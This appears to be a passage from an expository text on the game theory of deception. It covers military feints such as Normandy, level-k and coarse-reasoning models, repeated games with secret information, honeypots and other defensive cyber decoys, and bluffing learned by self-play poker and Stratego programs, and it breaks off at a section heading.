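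Small decoys don't work well against good intelligence. Suppose p(x) = 3x² − 2x³, so that the report is right 84 per cent of the time when three quarters of the army is at the true target. A large decoy can still produce a false report, but if the Allies always used one, the Germans would learn to expect the attack at the place the report didn't name. The Allies therefore randomize, sending everything to the true target in about 14 campaigns out of 15. In the other, they put three quarters of their forces on the decoy and attack with the remaining quarter. The Germans send 94 per cent of their forces to the place the report names, and either plan then gives the Allies a payoff of 0.06. Hendricks and McAfee compare this to a play in American football in which the quarterback jogs off alone with the ball while the rest of the team runs the other way.

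Better intelligence doesn't always help the defender. The Allies' payoff approaches 1/2 when reports are almost worthless, falls to zero when p(x) = x, and rises again to 1/4 as reports become almost perfect. With near-perfect reports, the Allies can make a false report almost certain by placing just over half of their army at the decoy.

In both equilibria the Germans know how often reports are wrong, so they make no systematic error. But when intelligence is poor and the report is wrong, the probability they assign to the true target falls from 0.50 to 0.24, which is what the Allies wanted. In that case the feint meets the intention and accuracy tests, much as a poker bluff does. It also meets the alternative-message test, because without a decoy the report would have been correct.

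Normandy doesn't fit very well as Hendricks and McAfee's example of the case with poor intelligence. In that equilibrium the defender divides his forces fairly evenly, leaning only slightly towards the place named in the report, and the decoy is smaller than the real attack. But the Allies' bombing favoured the decoy by two to one, and the Germans kept guarding Calais after the Normandy landing had begun. Still, one campaign can't refute a theory about probabilities, because even a defender who plays perfectly will sometimes guess badly.

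### An enemy's word

The model also depends on feints using up resources. Bombing and manoeuvres do, but inflatable tanks cost almost nothing compared with an invasion. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) therefore treats the feint as a free message. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* gives the Allies these payoffs, exaggerated for clarity, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain.

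| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies land at Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies land at Normandy | 1 | −1 |

This is another version of matching pennies. In equilibrium, the Allies land at Calais with probability 2/5, the Germans defend it with probability 3/5, and the Allies gain 1/5 on average. Letting the Allies first send a message that doesn't itself affect the payoffs leaves these results unchanged, because the Allies would only lose by telling the Germans anything useful.

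Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, points out that this analysis doesn't explain why the Germans acted on a message that was easy to fake. It also doesn't explain why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't feint at Normandy and land at Calais, where success was worth more.

In Crawford's solution, some people reason only a few steps ahead, starting from the literal meaning of a message, as if senders told the truth and receivers believed them. An Allied commander who takes one step from there expects the Germans to believe the message, so he feints at Normandy and lands at Calais. A German commander who expects the truth defends the place where he sees preparations, while one who takes another step expects a lie and defends the other place. An Allied commander who foresees this second response prepares openly at Calais and lands there.

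Alongside these players are sophisticated ones, who know how common each way of thinking is and choose the best response to the whole mixture. Suppose that 100 Allied commanders are made up as follows:

| Allied commander | Number | Shows preparations at | Lands at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the Germans to believe him | 70 | Normandy | Calais |
| Expects the Germans to assume a trick | 20 | Calais | Calais |
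| Sophisticated | 10 | Calais | Normandy |

Suppose that of 100 German commanders, 50 believe what they see, 20 assume the opposite and 30 are sophisticated. All the unsophisticated Allies land at Calais, because each thinks he has outwitted the Germans and so attacks the more valuable target. A sophisticated German therefore defends Calais whatever he sees. A sophisticated Allied commander knows this, so he attacks Normandy. He feints at Calais because more Germans believe what they see than assume the opposite. The 50 believers and the 30 sophisticated Germans then defend the wrong place, which gives him an average payoff of 0.6, three times the ordinary equilibrium payoff. Feinting at Normandy and attacking Calais would give him only 0.5, because the sophisticated Germans would be defending Calais.

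Crawford argues that no sensible equilibrium has sophisticated Allies landing at Calais. If they did, sophisticated Germans would know that every kind of Allied commander was going there and defend it, so Normandy would be the better target. In this example, the argument holds only if a fair number of Germans are sophisticated. If only 10 in 100 were sophisticated and 70 were believers, Calais would be worth attempting because it is the bigger prize. If the two prizes were closer in value, fewer sophisticated Germans would be enough for the argument to hold.

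When sophisticated players are common on both sides, they cancel out each other's attempts to exploit the rest, and the result is the same as if nobody had sent a message.

Believers in this example count as deceived under every test. The sophisticated German's case is less clear. Hendricks and McAfee say that Crawford's sophisticated sender sometimes "fools" a sophisticated receiver, but Crawford puts "deceived" in quotation marks. Before he sees anything, the sophisticated German thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a landing at Normandy. Preparations at Calais raise it to 33 per cent, because only 30 Allied commanders in 100 make them and 10 of those land at Normandy, so the feint moves his belief closer to the truth. He still defends Calais, because that is the better bet whenever the chance of a landing there is above 40 per cent. He loses because he is facing one of the few commanders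 who land at Normandy, and he would have lost even if he had seen no preparations.

A true message can also mislead someone who expects a lie. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or by the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits beside the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick to keep him away, takes that road and runs into the ambush. Kongming deceives him by anticipating his reasoning, like the senders in Gneezy's game who told the truth hoping to be disbelieved.

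Some laboratory evidence supports this kind of reasoning. Crawford discusses an experiment that Wang, Spezio and Camerer published in 2010, in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver wanted to match the true number, but in one treatment the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number two higher. In equilibrium, the reports would then carry no information and the receiver would always choose 3. In the experiment, senders exaggerated, but their reports still rose with the true number, and receivers trusted them more than they should have.

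### A defender who knows only averages

Crawford's believers are easy to fool because they take messages literally. Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) show in *Towards a Theory of Deception* that people who use Bayes' rule and have accurate statistics about their opponents can also be fooled if those statistics aren't detailed enough.

In their example, Ana and Karl play a zero-sum game twice. They choose at the same moment, and both learn the result of the first round before the second. The table gives Ana's payoffs, which are Karl's losses.

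| | Karl plays Left | Karl plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana plays Up | 5 | 3 |
| Ana plays Down | 0 | 7 |
| Ana plays Bottom | 5.5 | 0 |

In the ordinary equilibrium, Ana plays Up with probability 7/9 and Down with probability 2/9, and Karl plays Left with probability 4/9. She earns 35/9 a round, or about 7.8 over the two rounds. Karl learns nothing about her second move from her first, so she has no reputation to build.

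Now suppose there are two equally common types of Ana. The coarse type knows only how often Karl plays Left across the two rounds combined, which turns out to be half the time. She therefore expects Up to be worth 4, Down 3.5 and Bottom 2.75, so she plays Up twice. She seems mechanical, but she is choosing what looks best to her. The rational type fully understands Karl's strategy and plays Up first and Down second.

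Karl knows only how each type behaves on average across the two rounds. He correctly believes that the coarse type always plays Up and that the rational type plays Up half the time, but he doesn't know that the rational type always plays Up in the first round and Down in the second.

In the first round he expects Up with probability 3/4. Left would then cost him 3.75 on average and Right 4, so he plays Left. When he sees Up, he works out the probability that he is facing the coarse type:

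(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

He now expects Up in the second round with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. He therefore expects to lose 4.17 if he plays Left and 3.67 if he plays Right, so he switches to Right. The rational Ana plays Down and gets 7.

She earns 5 + 7 = 12, against about 7.8 in the ordinary equilibrium. She gives up half a point in the first round, where Bottom would have earned her 5.5. But playing Bottom would have shown Karl that she was the rational type, and her best result would then have been 11. Karl loses only 8 to the coarse type, so he loses 10 on average.

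If Karl understood the two strategies, he would know that both types open with Up, so he would keep the probability of the coarse type at 1/2. He would play Right in the first round and Left in the second, and the rational Ana would earn only 3. Her plan works because Karl is wrong about how she plays in each round. It meets all four tests for deception.

Ettinger and Jehiel connect Karl's mistake with what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and overlook the situation. Karl treats Up as a sign of what Ana is like, although everyone plays it in the first round. They find the same error in the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. A soft voice and white feet are normally good evidence that the mother goat is at the door, but they are no evidence once the kids have told the wolf what they check for.

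Karl would not discover his mistake with practice, however many opponents he met, because the averages he keeps are right. To notice it, he would have to keep separate records for each round. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, argues that people in complex environments face too many different situations to gather enough evidence about each, so they are likely to rely on summaries like Karl's. That seems plausible for a war or a negotiation, though less so for a game with only two rounds.

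### Telling the truth until it matters

Ana's trick resembles one that German counter-intelligence tried in the Second World War. After capturing radio operators from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, the Germans kept the transmitters running and sent Moscow accurate and important information. They apparently hoped to win its trust and then mislead it at a decisive moment. The plan failed when the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, got a warning to Moscow.

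Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, turned this story into a laboratory game of twenty periods. In each period a sender saw whether a number was 0 or 1 and reported it to a receiver, who tried to guess the number and then learned whether the report had been true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth, and the rest were people who gained when the receiver guessed wrong. In the main version the human senders had to lie about half the time but could choose when, and the receivers knew how often the human senders lied.

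About 27 per cent of the senders told the truth four times and lied in the fifth period. They earned well because receivers trusted them too much then and did worse against them than against other human senders. In equilibrium all the strategies that senders use should pay equally well, so this one could not be so common. If such liars outnumbered the senders who were still truthful, receivers who understood this would bet against the report, and a liar would do better to tell the truth.

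A receiver who reasons like Karl would trust these senders. He knows that people lie half the time overall, and he assumes that the chance of a lie is one half in every period. Out of 100 senders, he expects all 20 machines to tell the truth four times in a row, but only 80/16, or 5, of the people. After four true reports, he therefore thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sender is a machine and a 90 per cent chance that the next report is true.

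Ettinger and Jehiel find that their theory fits the results reasonably well if three quarters of the players reason coarsely. The share of senders using the tactic hardly changed when the fifth period counted ten times as much, or when only one sender in ten was a machine, although in equilibrium it should have changed in both cases. But when the game ended straight after the fifth period, the share fell to 5 per cent. Their theory doesn't explain this well, because a coarse receiver is just as easy to exploit in the last period of a game as in the middle. They suggest that senders may be less inclined to expect others to reason naively when the important period is also the last.

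### A move the other side doesn't know about

Karl misjudges how often Ana will use a move, but he knows that she has it. In a hypergame, the players may be playing different games, because one of them doesn't know everything that the other can do. Harsanyi's method doesn't help a player who has never thought of the true possibility, because Bayesian updating can't add a possibility that he hasn't considered.

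Kulkarni and Fu (2021), in *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception*, give an abstract example that works like this. Every night a watchman either guards a wall or sits indoors. A thief has a ladder that the watchman doesn't know about. He thinks the wall can't be climbed, so both choices seem safe to him and he might make either. She keeps the ladder hidden until a night when he is indoors, then climbs over. If she had brought it out earlier, he would have guarded the wall every night and she would never have got in.

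If the watchman decides by tossing a coin each night, the chance that he guards the wall every night is less than one in a thousand after ten nights, and it approaches zero as the thief keeps waiting. Kulkarni and Fu prove that in games of this kind, hiding a move can help a player who only needs to win with probability one, but not a player who needs a plan that works whatever the opponent does, because the watchman could, by luck, guard the wall for ever.

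They call the thief's strategy deceptive because she deliberately controls what the watchman believes. But she sends him no false signal. He already believed the wall was safe, and she only avoids correcting him. She is withholding, even though his mistake is as systematic as any of Karl's.

### Being wrong in general and being wrong this time

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani use the word "deception" only for the kind of false belief that equilibrium rules out. Ettinger and Jehiel take the same view, saying that someone who perfectly understands an opponent's strategy can't be deceived. Sobel disagrees, because a receiver who is right about how senders behave can still end up further from the truth in a particular case.

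Two German commanders might face the small decoy in Hendricks and McAfee's model with different beliefs about their intelligence reports. One knows that the reports are wrong 24 per cent of the time, and the other thinks they are wrong 5 per cent of the time. In 100 campaigns, each gets 24 false reports. The first commander has allowed for them as well as he can. The second leaves the true target almost undefended in 24 campaigns but expects to do so in only five. On Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's view, the second commander is different because he would be better off if he understood his enemy.

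Yet the Allies did the same thing to both men, for the same reason, and drew both towards the wrong place. Like the adapted firefly, the first commander knew the odds but couldn't tell which signals were false, so it seems odd to say that the Allies didn't deceive him. That view would also imply that the competitive aunt and the bluffing poker player aren't deceiving anyone.

A systematic error isn't enough for deception either. The coarse Ana earns 8 against Karl, slightly more than the 7.8 of ordinary equilibrium, because he is wrong about how people play. But she has no plan to mislead him, and when she plays Up, he correctly becomes more confident that she is the coarse type.

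Sobel's view handles these cases better, but it doesn't distinguish a mistake that experience could correct from one that nobody could avoid. Under his view, the thief also deceives by keeping her ladder out of sight, since the watchman would have learned the truth if she had shown it.

The two views also need different evidence. To decide whether the Germans of 1944 made a systematic error, we would have to know how often they expected preparations like those at Calais to be false and how often such preparations are false. They evidently allowed for feints, since they took the Normandy landing for one. But there was only one invasion of this kind, so we can't compare their expectations with a record of similar cases. For Sobel's test, we need to know only whether some other display would have left them closer to the truth, and leaving out Patton's imaginary army would probably have done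 so.

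## Using secret information without giving it away in a repeated game

Someone who acts on the same secret repeatedly may give it away, because an opponent who watches what she does can work out what she knows. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) describe a trade-off between exploiting information for short-term gain and concealing it to keep a long-term advantage.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the basic theory in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, dates the reports to 1966–68 and recalls that they were hard to get. The reports began with gradual disarmament, where each side is unsure of the other's arsenal, and soon became more general. Aumann and Maschler published them in 1995 as a book, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

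In their basic game, chance picks one of two payoff tables with equal probability, and only one player learns which. The same table applies in every round. Each player sees the other's moves but not the payoffs. The game is zero-sum, and both players care about their average payoff over a long run. Renault (2018), an encyclopedia article with the same title as the book, gives three standard examples as tables of numbers without a story, but one about smuggling fits them fairly well.

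### Leaving the secret unused

Every night Ines lands her boat on the north beach or the south beach. Her buyer waits on the same beach all season, and only she knows which. Tom, a coastguard, patrols one beach a night. Ines earns 1 if she lands at the buyer's beach while Tom is at the other, and nothing otherwise. Tom finds out afterwards where she landed, but not whether she made a sale.

If the season lasts one night, she should go straight to the buyer. Tom has to guess, so she earns 1/2 on average. But if she does this every night, Tom knows the right beach after her first landing and patrols it from then on, so her expected total over 100 nights is still 1/2.

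If she tosses a coin each night instead, she reaches the right beach half the time and finds Tom elsewhere on half of those nights, which gives her an average of 1/4 a night, or 25 over the season. Tom learns nothing, because she would behave the same way wherever the buyer was. In the long run she can't do better.

Slightly favouring the buyer's beach works only for a while. If she lands there 60 per cent of the time, she earns 0.3 a night at first. But after 60 landings in the north and 40 in the south, the odds that the buyer is in the north are 1.5²⁰ to one, or more than 3,000 to one. She can safely use the secret on the last night, but that adds only 1/4 to her total.

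Half of her trips take her to an empty beach. These trips aren't false signals, though they may look like decoys, because Tom's probability for each beach stays at 1/2 wherever she lands. She is withholding, which isn't deception under any of the four tests. This holds even for the alternative-message test, because Tom wouldn't infer anything from a landing on the other beach either.

Keeping a secret in this way usually means not using it, but Sorin points out that a player can use a secret without revealing it when the opponent can't see every move. If Tom couldn't see landings on foggy nights, Ines could go straight to the buyer in fog and toss her coin in clear weather.

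### Using it at once

Now suppose one of the beaches is muddy, and only Ines knows which. She loses 1 if she lands on the muddy beach while Tom is there, and otherwise she neither gains nor loses. If she ignored what she knows, she would lose 1/4 a night on average.

She should land on the firm beach every night. Tom can tell which beach is firm after one landing, but this doesn't help him because he can't catch her there. Her landings aren't deceptive, because he can learn the whole truth from them.

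### Giving part of it away

In the remaining example, the buyer is back and Tom can also stay in harbour. The payoffs are artificial, but they make using the secret and ignoring it equally bad. These are Ines's earnings for a night:

| | Tom patrols the buyer's beach | Tom patrols the other beach | Tom stays in harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines lands at the buyer's beach | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Ines lands at the other beach | 0 | 4 | −2 |

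If she always lands at the buyer's beach, Tom soon patrols it every night and she earns nothing. If she tosses a coin each night, Tom stays in harbour, and her gains of 2 and losses of 2 cancel out.

She does best by choosing a beach at random once, before the season starts, and landing there every night. She picks the buyer's beach with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. After her first landing, Tom believes with probability 3/4 that the beach she used is the buyer's. If he patrols it, he is at the wrong beach one time in four, so she earns 4 × 1/4 = 1 on average. If he stays in harbour, she also earns 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1. Patrolling the other beach would be worse for him, because she would earn 3.

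To see why 3/4 is the right number, suppose she draws the buyer's beach with probability q. Tom then loses 4(1 − q) if he patrols her beach and 4q − 2 if he stays in harbour. A more honest lottery, with a higher q, reduces his loss from patrolling and increases his loss from staying in harbour. The two losses are equal when q = 3/4.

Tom can hold her to an average of 1 by tossing a coin each night to decide whether to stay in harbour or patrol the beach where she landed the night before. If she keeps to one beach, she averages 1, whichever beach it is. Moving from the empty beach to the buyer's earns her 3 that night, but moving back earns her −1, so switching doesn't raise her average.

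In about a quarter of seasons, the lottery sends Ines to the wrong beach. The probability Tom assigns to the buyer's true beach then falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so her landings are false signals. She wants him to act on them, because every patrol of the wrong beach earns her 4. She therefore meets the alternative-message test, and also the intention test if a shift in probabilities counts as a false belief. Tom makes no systematic error, since he knows how often the lottery sends her to the wrong beach.

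The accuracy test requires the sender to benefit. Ines averages 1 whether the lottery picks the right beach or the wrong one, so applying the test here raises the same difficulty as applying it to Nora's bluff in three-card poker.

On average the lottery makes Tom better informed, raising the probability he gives to the buyer's true beach from 1/2 to 5/8. Yet he loses 1 a night when he could have lost nothing. Ines is now using her secret to land at the right beach in three seasons out of four, so the harbour is no longer a safe choice for him. What he learns is a by-product of her using the secret.

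### The concave envelope

One formula covers all three examples. Let p be Tom's probability that the secret favours the north, and let u(p) be the most that Ines can average if she ignores the secret and Tom holds that belief. Aumann and Maschler proved that her long-run average is

cav u(p) = max Σ λₛ u(pₛ), where Σ λₛ pₛ = p

Here λₛ is the probability of leaving Tom with the posterior pₛ. Ines can split his belief into any posteriors that average to his prior, and then play on as if she had no secret. Her best result is the height, at his prior, of the concave envelope, which is the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph of u and never bends upwards. It has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph.

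| | Value of ignoring the secret, u(p) | At p = 1/2 | Best posteriors | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden buyer | p(1 − p) | 1/4 | 1/2 (reveal nothing) | 1/4 |
| Muddy beach | −p(1 − p) | −1/4 | 0 and 1 (reveal everything) | 0 |
| Buyer, with a harbour | two peaks of height 1, at 1/4 and 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1 |

The graph for the hidden buyer is already concave, so a string stretched over it follows the graph exactly. The graph for the muddy beach sags between its two ends, so the string runs straight from one end to the other. The graph for the harbour drops to zero between two peaks, and the string joins the peaks.

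Ines can always produce the posteriors she wants. If the true state has prior probability P and posterior probability Pₛ after action s, she takes s in that state with probability λₛPₛ/P. For the harbour, this is (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4, as in her lottery. The prosecutor who designed an investigation used the same mathematics to choose the judge's beliefs, but had to commit to the design in advance. Ines doesn't have to commit to her lottery, because both of its results give her the same payoff.

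Ines can't beat the envelope because the total change in Tom's beliefs is limited. If we square each change in his probability and add the squares over the season, the expected total is at most p(1 − p), which is 1/4 here. So his probability can change by 0.1 or more on at most 25 nights on average, however long the season lasts. On nearly all the other nights, Ines plays almost as if she had no secret, and Tom can hold her to about u at his current belief.

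In a game of n rounds, the informed player's average winnings per round can exceed the envelope by at most a constant divided by √n. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) studies games that would be fair if nobody had a secret. Her total winnings in these games can keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds, because her actions gradually reveal what she knows.

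Secrets can also change during the game. In *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019), the opponent's belief drifts back towards the long-run odds whenever the informed player reveals nothing. Her best strategy may therefore be to reveal something at some of the opponent's beliefs and stay silent at others. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extend the theory to other payoffs that depend only on the long run. The informed player can still guarantee herself the envelope, but the uninformed player can't always keep her from getting more.

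### A defender with a decoy

Security researchers use similar games to study defenders who hide which of several targets is real. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an attacker moves across a four-by-four grid that contains two sites. The real asset is at the nearer site, four moves away, with probability 0.8, and otherwise at the farther site, six moves away. Only the defender knows which. At each step the attacker moves and the defender fortifies one site. The defender gains 1 for each step spent fortifying the real site and loses 25 if the attacker reaches it. The game ends when the attacker reaches either site or runs out of time.

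In equilibrium, the defender begins by fortifying the farther site with probability 0.71 if it is real and 0.16 if it isn't. When the attacker sees this, the probability of the farther site rises from 0.20 to

0.2 × 0.71 / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) = 0.53

On one path that Pan and colleagues trace, the defender then keeps fortifying the farther site whichever one is real, so the attacker's belief stays at 0.53 for two more moves, until the path forks. The defender loses about 9.6 on average in either direction, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one.

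The defender's first move points to the wrong site in about 19% of games. A defender who always fortified the real site would do just as well against an attacker who follows the equilibrium. But an attacker could learn to go wherever that defender starts building, so occasional decoys protect the secret in other games, much as occasional bluffs protect a poker player's good hands.

The defender averages −16.68, compared with −20.6 if everyone knew which site was real. Pan and colleagues attribute this 19 per cent improvement to "purposefully allocating to the decoys". They call the behaviour purposeful deception because it arises only where it improves the defender's result.

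The paper's payoffs suggest that most of the improvement comes from secrecy alone. Suppose the defender fortified the nearer site at every step, whichever site was real. The attacker would learn nothing and would do best to go straight to the nearer site. The defender would get 4 − 25 = −21 if that site was real and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × (−21) = −16.8. Withholding alone therefore accounts for 3.80 of the 3.92 points of improvement, and false signals add only 0.12.

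### Hiding what one can do

A player may also want to hide an ability. In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Milzman and Maity (2026) study games in which two players move continuously. Their movements depend linearly on their efforts, and their payoffs depend on the squares of distances and efforts. In one example, a pursuer chases an evader across a plane for ten units of time. The evader is 1.5 times as effective along one axis as along the other. The pursuer doesn't know which axis is the stronger one, and can see the evader's movements but not the effort behind them.

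Every equilibrium of the kind Milzman and Maity consider has two phases. At first, both types of evader move in exactly the same way, although this takes them different amounts of effort. Then each type starts to use its own strength, and the pursuer immediately knows which type it is facing. The evader mainly has to decide when to switch.

The pursuer starts much stronger, but the advantage passes to the evader around time 5. In all four versions that Milzman and Maity compute, the evader does best by hiding for part of the game. As the change in strength becomes more sudden, the best time to stop hiding moves closer to 5, and the evader gains more from hiding.

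Milzman and Maity call this type deception, but the pursuer's probabilities stay at one half while the evader is hiding, so the evader is only withholding. Their method also excludes anything like Ines's lottery, because the pursuer's belief can only stay at the prior or jump to certainty. The evader chooses a plan before learning its type, and they leave open whether each type would want to keep to the plan afterwards.

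### A network with honeypots

A honeypot is a fake computer or service that attracts intruders, wastes their time and records their methods. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, model a network in which every machine looks either busy or idle. Real machines can't choose how they look, because it depends on their work. Honeypots can choose, but it is expensive for them to look busy. The attacker sees how a machine looks and decides whether to attack. One of their numerical examples has these payoffs:

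| | Attacker's payoff from attacking | Defender's payoff if attacked | Defender's payoff if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real machine, busy | 30 | −40 | 0 |
| Real machine, idle | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Honeypot, busy | −110 | 15 | −85 |
| Honeypot, idle | −20 | 5 | −5 |

Suppose the network has 1,000 machines, of which 289 are honeypots, and half of the real machines look busy. In equilibrium, about 97 honeypots look busy and 192 look idle. A machine that looks busy then has a 97/453, or 21 per cent, probability of being a honeypot, and one that looks idle has a 192/547, or 35 per cent, probability.

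At 21 per cent, the attacker expects to break even by attacking, and attacks 80 per cent of busy machines. A busy honeypot then earns the defender 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × (−85) = −5, the same as an idle one. At 35 per cent, the attacker would lose by attacking, so it leaves every idle machine alone.

Without honeypots, the attacker would attack every machine and the defender would lose 30 per real machine on average. With honeypots, the loss is about 18, including the cost of running them. Most of the reduction comes from the idle real machines, which the attacker is now deterred from attacking.

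A honeypot that looks busy sends a false signal, because it lowers the probability the attacker gives to its being a honeypot from 29 to 21 per cent. An idle honeypot raises that probability, which makes the attacker better informed. An idle real machine also raises it, which misleads the attacker and protects the machine.

The accuracy test would therefore class about 355 idle real machines as deceivers. Fallis and Lewis could avoid this result because they require the benefit to explain why the sender uses the signal, and these machines look idle only because they have little to do. It would be more natural to say that the defender deceives the attacker with the busy honeypots, and that the idle real machines benefit from the attacker's uncertainty.

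### Calling all of it deception

Security researchers use "deception" for much more than honeypots. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu survey 24 articles in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) and sort the defences in them into six types. They use Mahon's broadest definition, under which someone deceives by intentionally keeping another person from acquiring a true belief. They call hiding the truth crypsis and creating a specific false belief mimesis, both terms borrowed from biology.

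| Type | What the defender does | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | alters sensitive data | sending a false location to a phone service | crypsis |
| Moving target defence | keeps changing or randomizing the system | placing intrusion detectors at random | crypsis |
| Obfuscation | surrounds real data with useless data | a browser add-on that makes random searches | crypsis |
| Mixing | uses exchanges to break links between records | cars that swap pseudonyms at a junction | crypsis |
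| Honey-x | makes traps look valuable | honeypots | mimesis |
| Attacker engagement | influences an intruder over a longer period | letting an intruder stay in order to watch | mimesis |

Moving target defence is often just a mixed strategy. In one surveyed article, a defender with too few intrusion detectors to cover a network places them at random, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not where the detectors are. The defender is much like a penalty taker who wants to be unpredictable, and doesn't deceive by any of the four tests.

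The distinction between crypsis and mimesis doesn't quite match the one between withholding and false signalling either. A phone can hide its true location by reporting a false one. Pawlick and colleagues likewise class decoys as hiding, because the decoys in the work they survey mostly serve to conceal the real target.

A broad term has practical advantages. Someone protecting a network wants attackers to waste their effort, and may not care whether the attackers are misinformed or guessing. A single defence can also misinform attackers and keep them guessing. One described in the surveyed articles sends decoy traffic through a network and randomizes the routes, and the same kinds of game can describe both measures. Pawlick and colleagues admit that the breadth of the word limits its depth, and they offer their six types as a remedy.

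But Pawlick and colleagues' definition of deception covers more than they seem to want. Encrypting a file intentionally keeps other people from learning what is in it, so by this definition it should count as deception. Yet they list cryptography among the conventional defences that deception has to supplement.

Zhu, Anwar and colleagues (2021) draw the boundary of deception differently. In *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*, they describe the key idea of defensive deception as manipulating an attacker's beliefs so that the attacker makes worse decisions. They remark that it is "interesting" to treat moving target defence and obfuscation as kinds of deception.

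In *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) call a receiver "deceivable" when senders with different information send the same message, so that she learns only a range. They call her "undeceivable" when she can work out the exact truth, even if every report she gets is false. By these definitions, a council is deceivable when its engineer truthfully reports "above 0.3", but undeceivable when it sees through her constant exaggeration.

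Using one word for both hiding and misleading also makes it easy to credit false signals with gains that come from secrecy, such as the 19 per cent improvement that Pan and colleagues report. A defender who made that mistake might pay for elaborate decoys when treating both sites alike would have worked almost as well.

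## Bluffs by programs trained to play Stratego and poker

Three-card poker is small enough to solve by hand, but the full game isn't. For larger games, researchers let a program play against itself millions of times and adjust its strategy as it goes. The program learns to bluff if bluffing improves its results, without anyone telling it to.

### How self-play leads to bluffing

A program can adjust its strategy by tracking regret, which is how much more it would have won by doing something else. Suppose two copies of a program play the three-card game, one in Nora's seat and one in Sam's. At first, Nora's copy tosses a coin to decide whether to bet a jack, and Sam's copy folds every queen to a bet. Checking a jack loses 1 chip. Betting it loses only 0.5 on average, because the bet wins 1 chip from a queen and loses 2 to a king. Tossing the coin loses 0.75 on average, so each jack adds 0.25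 to the regret for not betting. The program takes each action with probability proportional to that action's positive regret, so Nora's copy begins to bet every jack.

If Nora's copy also bets every king, a bet is equally likely to come from either card. Sam's copy would then break even by calling with a queen but lose 1 chip by folding, so its regret for not calling grows and it starts to call. Every bluff now loses 2 chips, and Nora's copy stops bluffing for a while. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages over all the hands approach an equilibrium. Sam's copy, for example, ends up calling with a queen one time in three on average.

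The regret after T hands is

R = max Σ [vₜ(a) − vₜ]

Here vₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in hand t, vₜ is what the program's own strategy earned on average, and the maximum is over all actions. Good rules for adjusting the strategy keep R below a constant times √T, so the regret per hand shrinks towards zero. When both players in a two-player zero-sum game have almost no regret per hand, neither could have gained much by playing a fixed strategy instead, so their average strategies are close to equilibrium.

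Poker has far too many complete plans to compare in this way. Counterfactual regret minimization instead keeps a separate tally at each information set, and this keeps the overall regret small. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta used a version of it to build Cepheus, which plays two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent could win only about a tenth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand) from Cepheus per 100 hands, so Bowling's team described the game as essentially solved.

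Cruder learning may also produce bluffs. Guazzini and Vilone (2009), in *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games*, simulated four players who became more likely to repeat an action after it won chips and less likely after it lost them. With middling hands, the players' raises did not fall steadily as the pot grew, which Guazzini and Vilone took as a sign of bluffing. This is weaker evidence than a calculated equilibrium because it doesn't show that the raises made better hands fold.

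### DeepNash

Cepheus needs a table with an entry for every information set. Such tables can handle about 10¹⁴ information sets, far too few for Stratego. In Stratego, a board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's Flag. When two pieces meet, the players reveal both and remove the lower-ranked one. The 10 is the strongest piece and the Scout, a 2, is one of the weakest. The Spy is weaker still but captures the 10 if it attacks first.

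Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network called DeepNash. They also changed the way it learns, because self-play can go round in circles, as the two poker programs did. Their method adds a penalty for departing from a reference strategy:

payoff − η log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + η log(ρ(b)/ρ₀(b))

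Here π(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a, ρ(b) is the probability that the opponent chooses action b, and π₀ and ρ₀ are the reference strategies. The number η sets the size of the penalty. One player's penalty is the other's bonus, so the game stays zero-sum, but the strategies now converge. The result isn't an equilibrium of the original game, so the program uses it as the new reference and trains again.

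Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, starting both players from a reference of 99.9 per cent heads and setting η to 0.2. In the first round, the player who wants the coins to match settles on playing heads 90 per cent of the time, and the other player settles on 26 per cent. The same equations give 47 and 39 per cent in the second round, then 48 and 50 per cent in the third, close to the equilibrium of 50 per cent for each player.

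DeepNash played 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website in April 2022 and won 42 of them, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking. It also won at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs.

### Three bluffs, and what the opponents believed

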